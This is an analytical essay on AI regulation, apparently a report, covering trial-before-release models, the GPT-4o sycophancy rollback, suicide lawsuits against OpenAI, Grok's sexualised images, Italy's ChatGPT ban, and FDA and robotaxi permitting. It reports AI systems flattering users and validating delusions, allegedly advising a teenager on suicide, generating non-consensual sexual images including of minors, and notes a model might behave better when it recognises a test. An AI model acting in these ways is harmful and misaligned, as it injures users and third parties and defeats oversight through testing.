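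Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) are more favourable to approval in the latest version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* than in earlier ones. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox, then uses the sandbox results to decide between public release and withdrawal. This two-stage rule now achieves the best outcome in the model. Their conclusion has changed over three years, which is a reason not to base a law on any single version of the model.

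Testing can also justify more ambition, so a cautious society with good trials might develop bolder products than one without them. In one of the 2024 version's numerical examples, the best level of innovation is 0.16 if the system has to be released to everyone at once, and 10.7 if society can test it first and withdraw it if necessary.

### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

All these models compare what could be lost by acting with what could be lost by not acting, which the strongest forms of the precautionary principle do not do. Kaivanto quotes one such form, which the president of Friends of the Earth put to a US Senate committee in 2002. It would prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

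Banning the medical chatbot might lead to the deaths of patients whom it would have advised well, so such a rule would forbid the ban as well as the release and the trial. Cass Sunstein warns of this paralysis. He thinks people overlook it because they notice some dangers, often new or vivid ones, and neglect others.

Precautions can create dangers of their own. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced them with other chemicals. Kaivanto notes that some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and that some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries. The phase-out may still have been right, but regulators could not have established that by considering only the ozone layer.

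Defenders of precaution can reply by limiting it to catastrophic or irreversible harm, much as the Rio Declaration does. Sunstein himself has supported such a principle for catastrophes. If releasing a model might help someone start a pandemic, and holding it back would mean slower office software, only the release triggers the principle, so the contradiction disappears.

This reply works only when just one option could lead to catastrophe. If a model that might help attackers is also the best way to protect hospitals and power grids from them, both options could be catastrophic, and someone still has to compare the two dangers. The narrower principle also does not cover harms that are severe for a few people but not catastrophic for society.

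### What the calculation leaves out

The trial has an average loss of 1.1, but there is a 10% chance that the loss will be 20. The people who suffer that loss may not benefit from the later release, and they may not even be users. The average would be the same if the trial took place in a poor town and only rich towns got the finished product, or if nobody in the poor town had agreed to take part.

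The probabilities are also much less certain than the example suggests. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of forecasters and experts on extreme risks from AI in which the 75th-percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate. Suppose estimates of the chance of harm in the example ranged from 0.3% to 30%. After accounting for the losses from delay, someone who believed the lowest figure would release immediately, someone who believed the highest would ban the capability, and most people in between would want a trial. The detection rate is equally uncertain, and a model that recognises the trial as a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

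A rights-based rule can forbid a trial even if everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose a provider tests a realistic image editor, and some users make sexual pictures of women they know. The trial plan is still worth +68.9, but a few women would suffer a serious wrong so that the provider could learn whether to release the product. If each woman has a right against this, the benefit to later users cannot justify it.

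One way to express this mathematically is to give the violation a value of minus infinity. Kaivanto calls values that people refuse to trade off "protected values", and points out that ordinary decision theory cannot accommodate them. Infinite values also bring back Sunstein's problem, because any action with even a tiny chance of violating someone's right would have a value of minus infinity, and so would most alternatives.

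A more workable approach is to treat the right as a limit on which plans are allowed, and to compare expected values only among the plans that remain. The provider could run the trial with adult volunteers who may edit only photographs of themselves, and with a filter that blocks photographs of anyone else. Such a trial would reveal less about how strangers abuse the tool, so it might detect harm only 70% of the time. If it cost the same 1.1, the plan would be worth 90 − 60 − 1.1 = 28.9, which is less than half the value of the forbidden plan but still better than a ban.

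After a clean result, the chance that the image editor is harmful would still be about 3.2%. A rule that allowed no risk to the women would forbid the release as well, as it would after any trial that could miss a harm. The European instruments avoid this by allowing some residual risk once there are adequate safeguards, so someone still has to decide whether 3.2% is low enough.

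## How did each approach respond when harm appeared after release?

Correcting a harm after release may not be enough for some of the people it has already affected. OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update within days but took years to measure a less noticeable harm. The company behind the chatbot Grok let users make sexual images of real people, a harm almost anyone could have predicted. In Italy, a regulator had ChatGPT stopped before negotiating with OpenAI.

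### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

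The update had gone through four kinds of check before its release:

- Standard sets of test questions gave generally good results.
- Safety tests looked mostly at malicious users, and at answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Staff experts spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

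None of these checks measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The numbers were good, but a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a limited trial that failed because it recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A trial with ten times as many users would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

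The training had the same weakness as the testing, because both relied partly on users' approval. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's answers by several measures, called reward signals. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

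OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, and the whole episode lasted five days. The rollout finished on Friday. While staff watched the results over the weekend, users widely reported that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours.

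Nobody knows how many people were hurt. At most, all 500 million weekly users encountered the new version, and most of them probably got nothing worse than excessive praise. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any effort to find people who had acted on bad advice, or any compensation.

OpenAI changed its procedures. It promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good, to add tests for flattery, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It had also learned that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen much less a year earlier.

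### Distress in long conversations

Restoring the earlier GPT-4o did not make ChatGPT safe for everyone. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, reports their allegation that ChatGPT advised their son on methods and offered to help draft a note. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology for blocking conversations and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm.

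The parents also allege that OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, the company's monitoring detected the danger but nobody acted on it. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. This is one of the harms that build up over long use.

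Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of the share of users who might be at risk. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The third conversion below uses the same total.

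| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some people in any large population are in crisis and some of them will write to a chatbot about it. The estimates are also rough. OpenAI compares detecting these conversations to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

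Still, if ChatGPT answered badly to just 1% of the 1.2 million people in the first row, that would be 12,000 people a week.

By then, OpenAI had added safeguards to ChatGPT that pointed more users to crisis lines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and suggested breaks during long sessions. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers or judging ChatGPT's. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the subject.

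On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August 2025. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the rate rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the August version probably failed less often in ordinary use. Even so, a company that knew about the 27% rate before release would have had good reason to wait. OpenAI announced only in October that its standard tests for future models would cover emotional reliance and emergencies such as psychosis and mania.

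The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI set the standard, built the automatic grader and reported the score. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the answers they judged.

OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's flattery in five days, but it did not publish its first estimates of distress among users until almost three years after launching ChatGPT. The flattery was easier to notice because it reached everyone at once and users could post the silliest examples, while a conversation in which a lonely teenager becomes more and more hopeless is private.

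### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In early 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with similar ones so that one court could handle their shared questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, though other reports gave 12. By August the group had a trial judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

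The families' strict product liability claims depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which these rules would not apply. The families reply that OpenAI chose to design ChatGPT for emotional intimacy, and that this is a defect. They have also sued for negligence, which can apply to either a product or a service but requires them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

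Fifteen months after the Raines sued OpenAI, they were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as being in much the same position in December 2026. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT led him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If they can prove this, the new safeguards still failed to protect some of the users who most needed them.

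State governments have sued as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, following one from Florida in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. This charge is easier to argue than a claim that a chatbot caused a particular death, since the states can compare what the company advertised with what it knew.

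The states also rely on OpenAI's own disclosures about agents that misbehaved. Learning by deployment works best when companies publish their mistakes, but each admission can become evidence against them, so their lawyers may well recommend saying less. That is an argument for making some disclosures compulsory, so that the legal risk does not fall only on candid companies.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

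Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, users discovered that they could reply to someone's photograph on X, ask Grok to undress the person, and have the result appear publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users also did this to children, and that some images showed children in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm.

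The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It examined a sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days, and estimated that 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Vergnolle treats the 23,000 as a minimum, but it is extrapolated from a sample that would have contained about 100 such images, so chance alone could put the true number a fifth higher or lower. Neither estimate covers how many different people the images showed.

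*Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that on 7 January 2026 Grok was still producing sexualised images of women and minors. Two days later X restricted image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of these images but meant that people could pay for the abuse. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still get it to make such images in some cases.

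xAI took more than two weeks to announce a general restriction, although everybody could see the harm. It could have switched the feature off on the first day, since Grok runs on servers that the company controls, but it was unwilling to act.

Some governments moved faster. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines soon followed. All three had restored access by early February, after the company gave assurances. The blocks pressured X but could not remove pictures that people had already copied.

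Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December, more than ten months later. Vergnolle also mentioned intense pressure from the US government to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

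### A failure to prevent

A harm counts as a discovery if a competent assessor would not have thought of it or could not have tested for it. The Grok images meet neither condition. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and in August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that xAI's "spicy" video mode, launched that year, produced topless videos of Taylor Swift. A tester could have found the problem in an afternoon by uploading a photograph of himself.

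The DSA also required X to assess its risks, but Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a low risk. In the reports, X treated the protection of minors mainly as keeping them away from unsuitable content, so it paid little attention to children who appear in other people's pictures. Vergnolle argues that reports on the social network should also have covered Grok, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it.

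Staffing was also inadequate. Vergnolle cites reporting that xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. There was hardly anything to learn from the harm that followed, so it would be wrong to describe it as necessary for learning.

The preventive approach failed here too. The DSA required an assessment in advance, but the company decided what the assessment covered, and nobody made the company include Grok before the scandal. The AI Act's original list of prohibited practices, which was meant to name unacceptable uses of AI in advance, did not help either. A Commission review of the list identified a possible gap for systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to a Portuguese government notice, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório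 anual*.

EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to add a ban on AI "nudifier" apps, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) calls global outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December, 11 months after the Grok images began to spread. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The ban covers both the companies that supply these AI systems and those who use them to make the banned material.

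NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. A result this early is better evidence of how much work remains than of whether the ban will succeed. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission had meanwhile asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms.

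Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new prohibition when it was not vigorously enforcing the rules it had. The new ban does cover small websites that only undress people in images, which the DSA's risk assessments miss because they apply only to very large services. But the criticism is fair for X, because the regulator has not finished its DSA case after ten months and will not necessarily be quicker under the new ban.

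### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT much earlier. On 30 March 2023, four months after the launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice. It gave four main grounds:

- OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no apparent legal basis for using masses of personal data to train its models.
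- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although the terms of use set a minimum of 13, so children could get answers unsuitable for them.

The Garante also mentioned a recent data breach in which some users could see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and in April the Garante published a list of conditions for its return. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, four weeks after the block. By then it had explained more clearly how it used personal data in training and given people in Europe a form for objecting to this use. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people, so it let them ask for the statements to be deleted. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

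These were real improvements that OpenAI had not made in the four months before the order. But the ban also stopped people from using ChatGPT for harmless purposes. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of programmers in Italy on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. It then recovered, partly, it seems, because people found ways around the block, so the ban mostly affected people without the technical skill to evade it.

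The order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, combined the two approaches. It enforced a law that required OpenAI to have a legal basis before processing anyone's data, but only after ChatGPT had reached millions of people.

The Garante's concern about children now looks far-sighted, because it raised the issue two years before Adam Raine died, without any evidence of a death or serious injury. The immediate fix was a button to confirm the user's age, which a 12-year-old could also press. The Garante had also asked for a proper age verification system by the end of September 2023. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found the age checks inadequate, and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court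 in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

### Who got a remedy

The people harmed in these cases have received much less than the speed of some of the corrections suggests.

| Harm | Time to the main correction | What prompted it | Remedy for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | 5 days | Users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring | Return of the earlier version |
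| Distress in long conversations | Almost 3 years from ChatGPT's launch | OpenAI's measurements, with lawsuits under way | Safer answers for later users; lawsuits pending |
| Grok images | More than 2 weeks | Public outrage and government pressure | A ban that protects others in future |
| Data and age checks in Italy | 4 weeks from the order | The regulator | Rights to object and to have false statements deleted |

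Fines would not change the last column, because the money goes to public authorities. European data protection law lets people claim compensation, but each claimant has to show actual damage, and few would sue a company for training a model on their old blog posts.

From 9 December 2026, a new EU Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier for products that reach the market after that date. It will not help anyone in the cases above, but those cases show what it would and would not change.

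The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a European family in the Raines' position would avoid most of the argument the Californian families face over whether the software is a product or a service. Compensation can cover death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to mental health. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, the court can presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

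The directive does less for a woman whose picture someone altered with Grok. She could claim compensation if the images caused a recognised psychological illness, and the company could not reduce what it owes her by blaming the user who requested them. But she could not claim for the violation of her privacy alone. The same would be true of the Italians whose data OpenAI used. The directive therefore does not cover many harms to people's rights, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to claim for damage caused by AI under national fault-based liability rules.

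Under the directive, a company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the company keeps control of the product after release, as it does with a hosted chatbot, the test covers the whole period of control, including what is learned from deployment. Once it is known that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards, a company that leaves the fault in place can hardly rely on this defence. EU countries may also choose not to allow it in some cases.

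This division seems sensible. A company would be protected for a while against harms nobody could have found, but would be liable for those it ignored or was slow to correct. The Grok images would fall into the second group from the first day. OpenAI's flattering update is harder to place, but the defence looks weak there too, because some of the company's own testers had noticed something was wrong.

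### What each approach got right and wrong

Of these cases, OpenAI's handling of the flattering update best supports learning from deployment. The company noticed the problem quickly, reversed the change and published an unusually frank explanation. But letting the uneasy testers delay the launch for a week could have prevented the harm, and users would have lost very little. OpenAI's decision to let such concerns block a launch is a step towards prevention, prompted by what it learned from a release.

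On distress in long conversations, learning from deployment showed that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which no laboratory could have found. But OpenAI could have known without that figure that some suicidal people would use a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that some of them would talk to it for hours. It later built a test from long, difficult conversations based on real situations, and clinicians could have helped write a rougher version before release.

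The preventive approach correctly identified children as a group to worry about. The Garante asked about them in 2023, and the DSA required X to consider them before the Grok scandal. The mistake was to accept a declaration of age in the first case and to let the company choose what to assess in the second. Legislators also noticed a gap in the list of prohibited uses only after millions of images had appeared, so they too learned from deployment, and more slowly than OpenAI did.

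Comparing scandals also somewhat understates the benefits of prevention. When a company holds back a dangerous model, or a legal duty makes it fix one before release, there are no victims and usually no news story. Strict rules also have drawbacks that are hard to see, since nobody can name the people ChatGPT would have helped in Italy while it was unavailable there in April 2023. How quickly providers corrected harm in these cases depended less on which approach a country or company favoured than on whether outsiders could see the harm and whether the provider wanted to stop it.

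## What do medicines and driverless cars show about permission in stages?

xAI could have switched off Grok's image editing on the first day, but nobody could make it do so quickly. Drug companies and robotaxi operators have less freedom, because they need permits that an authority can restrict or withdraw. Their regulators also combine the two approaches. They demand evidence before the public uses a product, and they go on collecting it afterwards.

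### How a drug reaches patients

In the United States, a company needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this "approval regulation". The company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step. Companies run the tests the FDA wants because they need its permission.

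| Stage | Who takes the drug | What it mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Animals | Whether the drug looks safe enough to try on people |
| Phase I | A few dozen people, usually healthy | Basic toxicity |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Signs that the drug works, and common side effects |
| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands of patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks |
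| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Rare harms and slow ones |

An ethics board reviews each trial. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and they can leave the trial. The people who bear the risks of early testing have therefore agreed to them, unlike most people whom a new chatbot might harm.

After approving a drug, the FDA can order more studies. It also searches health records for patterns and collects reports of side effects, which companies must send and doctors may. If it finds a problem, it can change the drug's label, add a "boxed warning" (its most serious kind) or take the drug off the market. The company often acts first. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because a long trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it for over 18 months. By then, the drug had been on sale for five years and about 20 million Americans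 had used it.

### How much approval misses

The FDA usually decides whether to approve a drug based on trials with fewer than 1,000 patients and no more than six months of follow-up, according to MDedge, a medical news service. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of including even one case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect.

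*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often new risks emerge after approval. The study took all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings, and safety communications, which are public notices about a newly identified risk. At least one of these events occurred for 71 drugs, or 32%. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

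Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. The other drugs stayed on sale, and doctors knew more about whom they might hurt, so this doesn't mean that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of the drugs. But the study could count only the risks that somebody noticed and the FDA acted on, so the true number is probably higher.

Safety events were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with "accelerated approval" as for other drugs. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit while it finishes the trials that should confirm them. Safety events were also more frequent when the FDA approved a drug close to its own deadline. But speed alone doesn't explain the pattern. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, perhaps because they were the easy cases.

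A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had safety actions after approval. This figure isn't comparable with the 32% above because the newer study also counted ordinary new warnings on the label.

The FDA, often the model for people who want harm prevented before use, has been moving towards learning from use. It traditionally expected at least two adequate, well-controlled trials before approval. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, it has put more emphasis over the past decade on evidence gathered after approval. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) found that the number of studies supporting each approval has fallen steadily since 2016 (*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). This makes it more important that companies finish the studies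 they are still required to do after approval.

### Do companies finish the studies they owe?

Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 studies that the FDA had ordered in 2009 and 2010. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that after five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them and had not started 20%. The FDA replied that 88% of all its required studies were on schedule, according to The Rheumatologist. Both statements can be true because the FDA counts an unstarted study as on schedule until its planned starting date has passed.

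The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 lists 70% of 1,636 open requirements as on schedule. Following a single year's requirements is more informative. Of the 316 studies that the FDA ordered in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% by September 2024, and another 24% were late. The FDA had released companies from 20%, because the study was no longer feasible or useful or the company had withdrawn the drug. Companies also failed to send 13% of the annual progress reports due in 2024.

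*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a more favourable analysis, in which companies completed 76 of 88 trials that the FDA had attached to its approval of 59 drugs. This is a small set, since the FDA issues about 300 new requirements a year. Companies were also less likely to publish the results of safety trials (75%) than of efficacy trials (94%), though a system meant to catch harm should publish safety results more often.

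Confirmatory trials are often delayed, partly because the company can already sell the drug. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* concludes that companies seem to have little to lose once a drug is on sale, since US officials appear unwilling to revoke an approval. To address this problem, Congress in 2022 let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. A regulator of AI releases could easily copy that rule by requiring the next study to begin before the next stage does.

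### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency with the power to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI. Later that year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before sale*, in which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed FDA-style oversight for foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. Developers would have to show that a model was safe enough before release, and regulators would examine it throughout its life.

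The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, based *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) on a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. AI Now focuses on how the FDA makes companies produce knowledge, and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. Firms learned a great deal about how drugs work because they couldn't sell them otherwise, and AI Now hopes that similar demands would make AI less opaque. Opponents of licensing such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson expect it to bring "technological stagnation".

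Both AI Now and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug approval would transfer easily to general-purpose models.

#### A defined use

A company tests a drug on patients who have a particular condition, and the FDA approves it for that condition. Doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other conditions, so the FDA doesn't fully control how it is used. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has no single intended use to test. AI Now thinks the FDA's method fits finished applications best, and that it may be impossible to list a foundation model's possible harms in advance. The FDA already reviews medical devices that contain AI. A chatbot that advises patients about their medicines could go through something like a clinical trial, but the underlying model couldn't, because it also writes essays and computer code.

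#### A measurable outcome

Before a trial, the company and FDA staff agree on "end points", such as survival or the shrinking of a tumour. They also know roughly which side effects to look for, such as liver damage, which doctors have studied for decades and can measure. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of such indicators for catastrophic AI risks is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving the most advanced models. Their example of testers missing a danger they had not imagined is the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

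The objection is weaker for everyday harms. Clinicians can judge a chatbot's answers to a suicidal teenager, although those who helped OpenAI often disagreed. AI Now adds that regulators would need to measure benefits too. The FDA can accept a cancer drug with terrible side effects if patients live longer, but there is no agreed measure of a chatbot's benefits.

#### A product that stays the same

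Evidence about a drug accumulates because every patient gets the same molecule, but a provider may change its chatbot every month, and other companies fine-tune it. Carpenter and Ezell see no settled way to decide when a modified model is a new product that needs its own approval.

Since 2022, US law has let the manufacturer of a medical device ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This suits a program that its maker will retrain on more scans, but is less suitable for a general-purpose model because the provider may not know what a new version will be able to do.

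Another difference is that a failed drug hurts nobody while it sits on a shelf, whereas thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some approvals should come before a large training run.

#### A regulator that can stop sales

The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and commercial pressure helps it enforce its decisions. Insurers may refuse to pay for an unapproved drug, and a company with more drugs in development wants to stay on good terms with the agency. No US authority has an equivalent veto over chatbots. An authority that had one could probably enforce it against a few large companies that run models in their own data centres, since big training runs are hard to hide. It would have much less control over a small laboratory, a foreign developer or a model that people have already downloaded.

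Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI may not exist yet but could develop. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove drugs only after they went on sale. Congress required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this history has a weakness as a model for AI, because society may not recover from the worst disasters in time to learn from them.

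### California's permits for driverless cars

Like developers of general-purpose AI, makers of driverless cars can't list every situation their product will meet, so testing has to continue on real streets.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. Another agency decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Each deployment permit sets limits. In 2021 the DMV let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, serve the public only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and at no more than 30 miles an hour.

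In August 2023 the state let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after many collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over was sensible after most crashes but caused serious harm in this one, and Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions.

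The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, though Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The DMV judged the cars unsafe for the public. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because officials said they had not at first seen the part of the video that showed the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

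The woman was not a passenger and had not agreed to any trial. The permits were a form of public approval in place of individual consent from other road users, as van de Poel suggests for new technologies, but the state issued them despite objections from the city where most of the driving took place.

### Waymo's freeway ban

By November 2026, Waymo was giving rides in more than a dozen American cities. The California DMV had received repeated reports of Waymo cars entering construction zones. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already taken corrective action, but the DMV found that this hadn't solved the problem.

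On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit but still allowed the company to operate on city streets. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the faults, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states. It had already had to halt freeway rides in California once earlier in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

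Waymo said that there was no collision on Highway 101 and that nobody was hurt. Across more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026.

A good average does not contradict the DMV's decision, because cars can be safe on average and still have a problem on one kind of road. Suppose that 5% of the miles were on freeways, that people crash equally often per mile on every kind of road, and that Waymo's cars were no safer than people on freeways. The cars would still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall if they had 86% fewer on all other roads.

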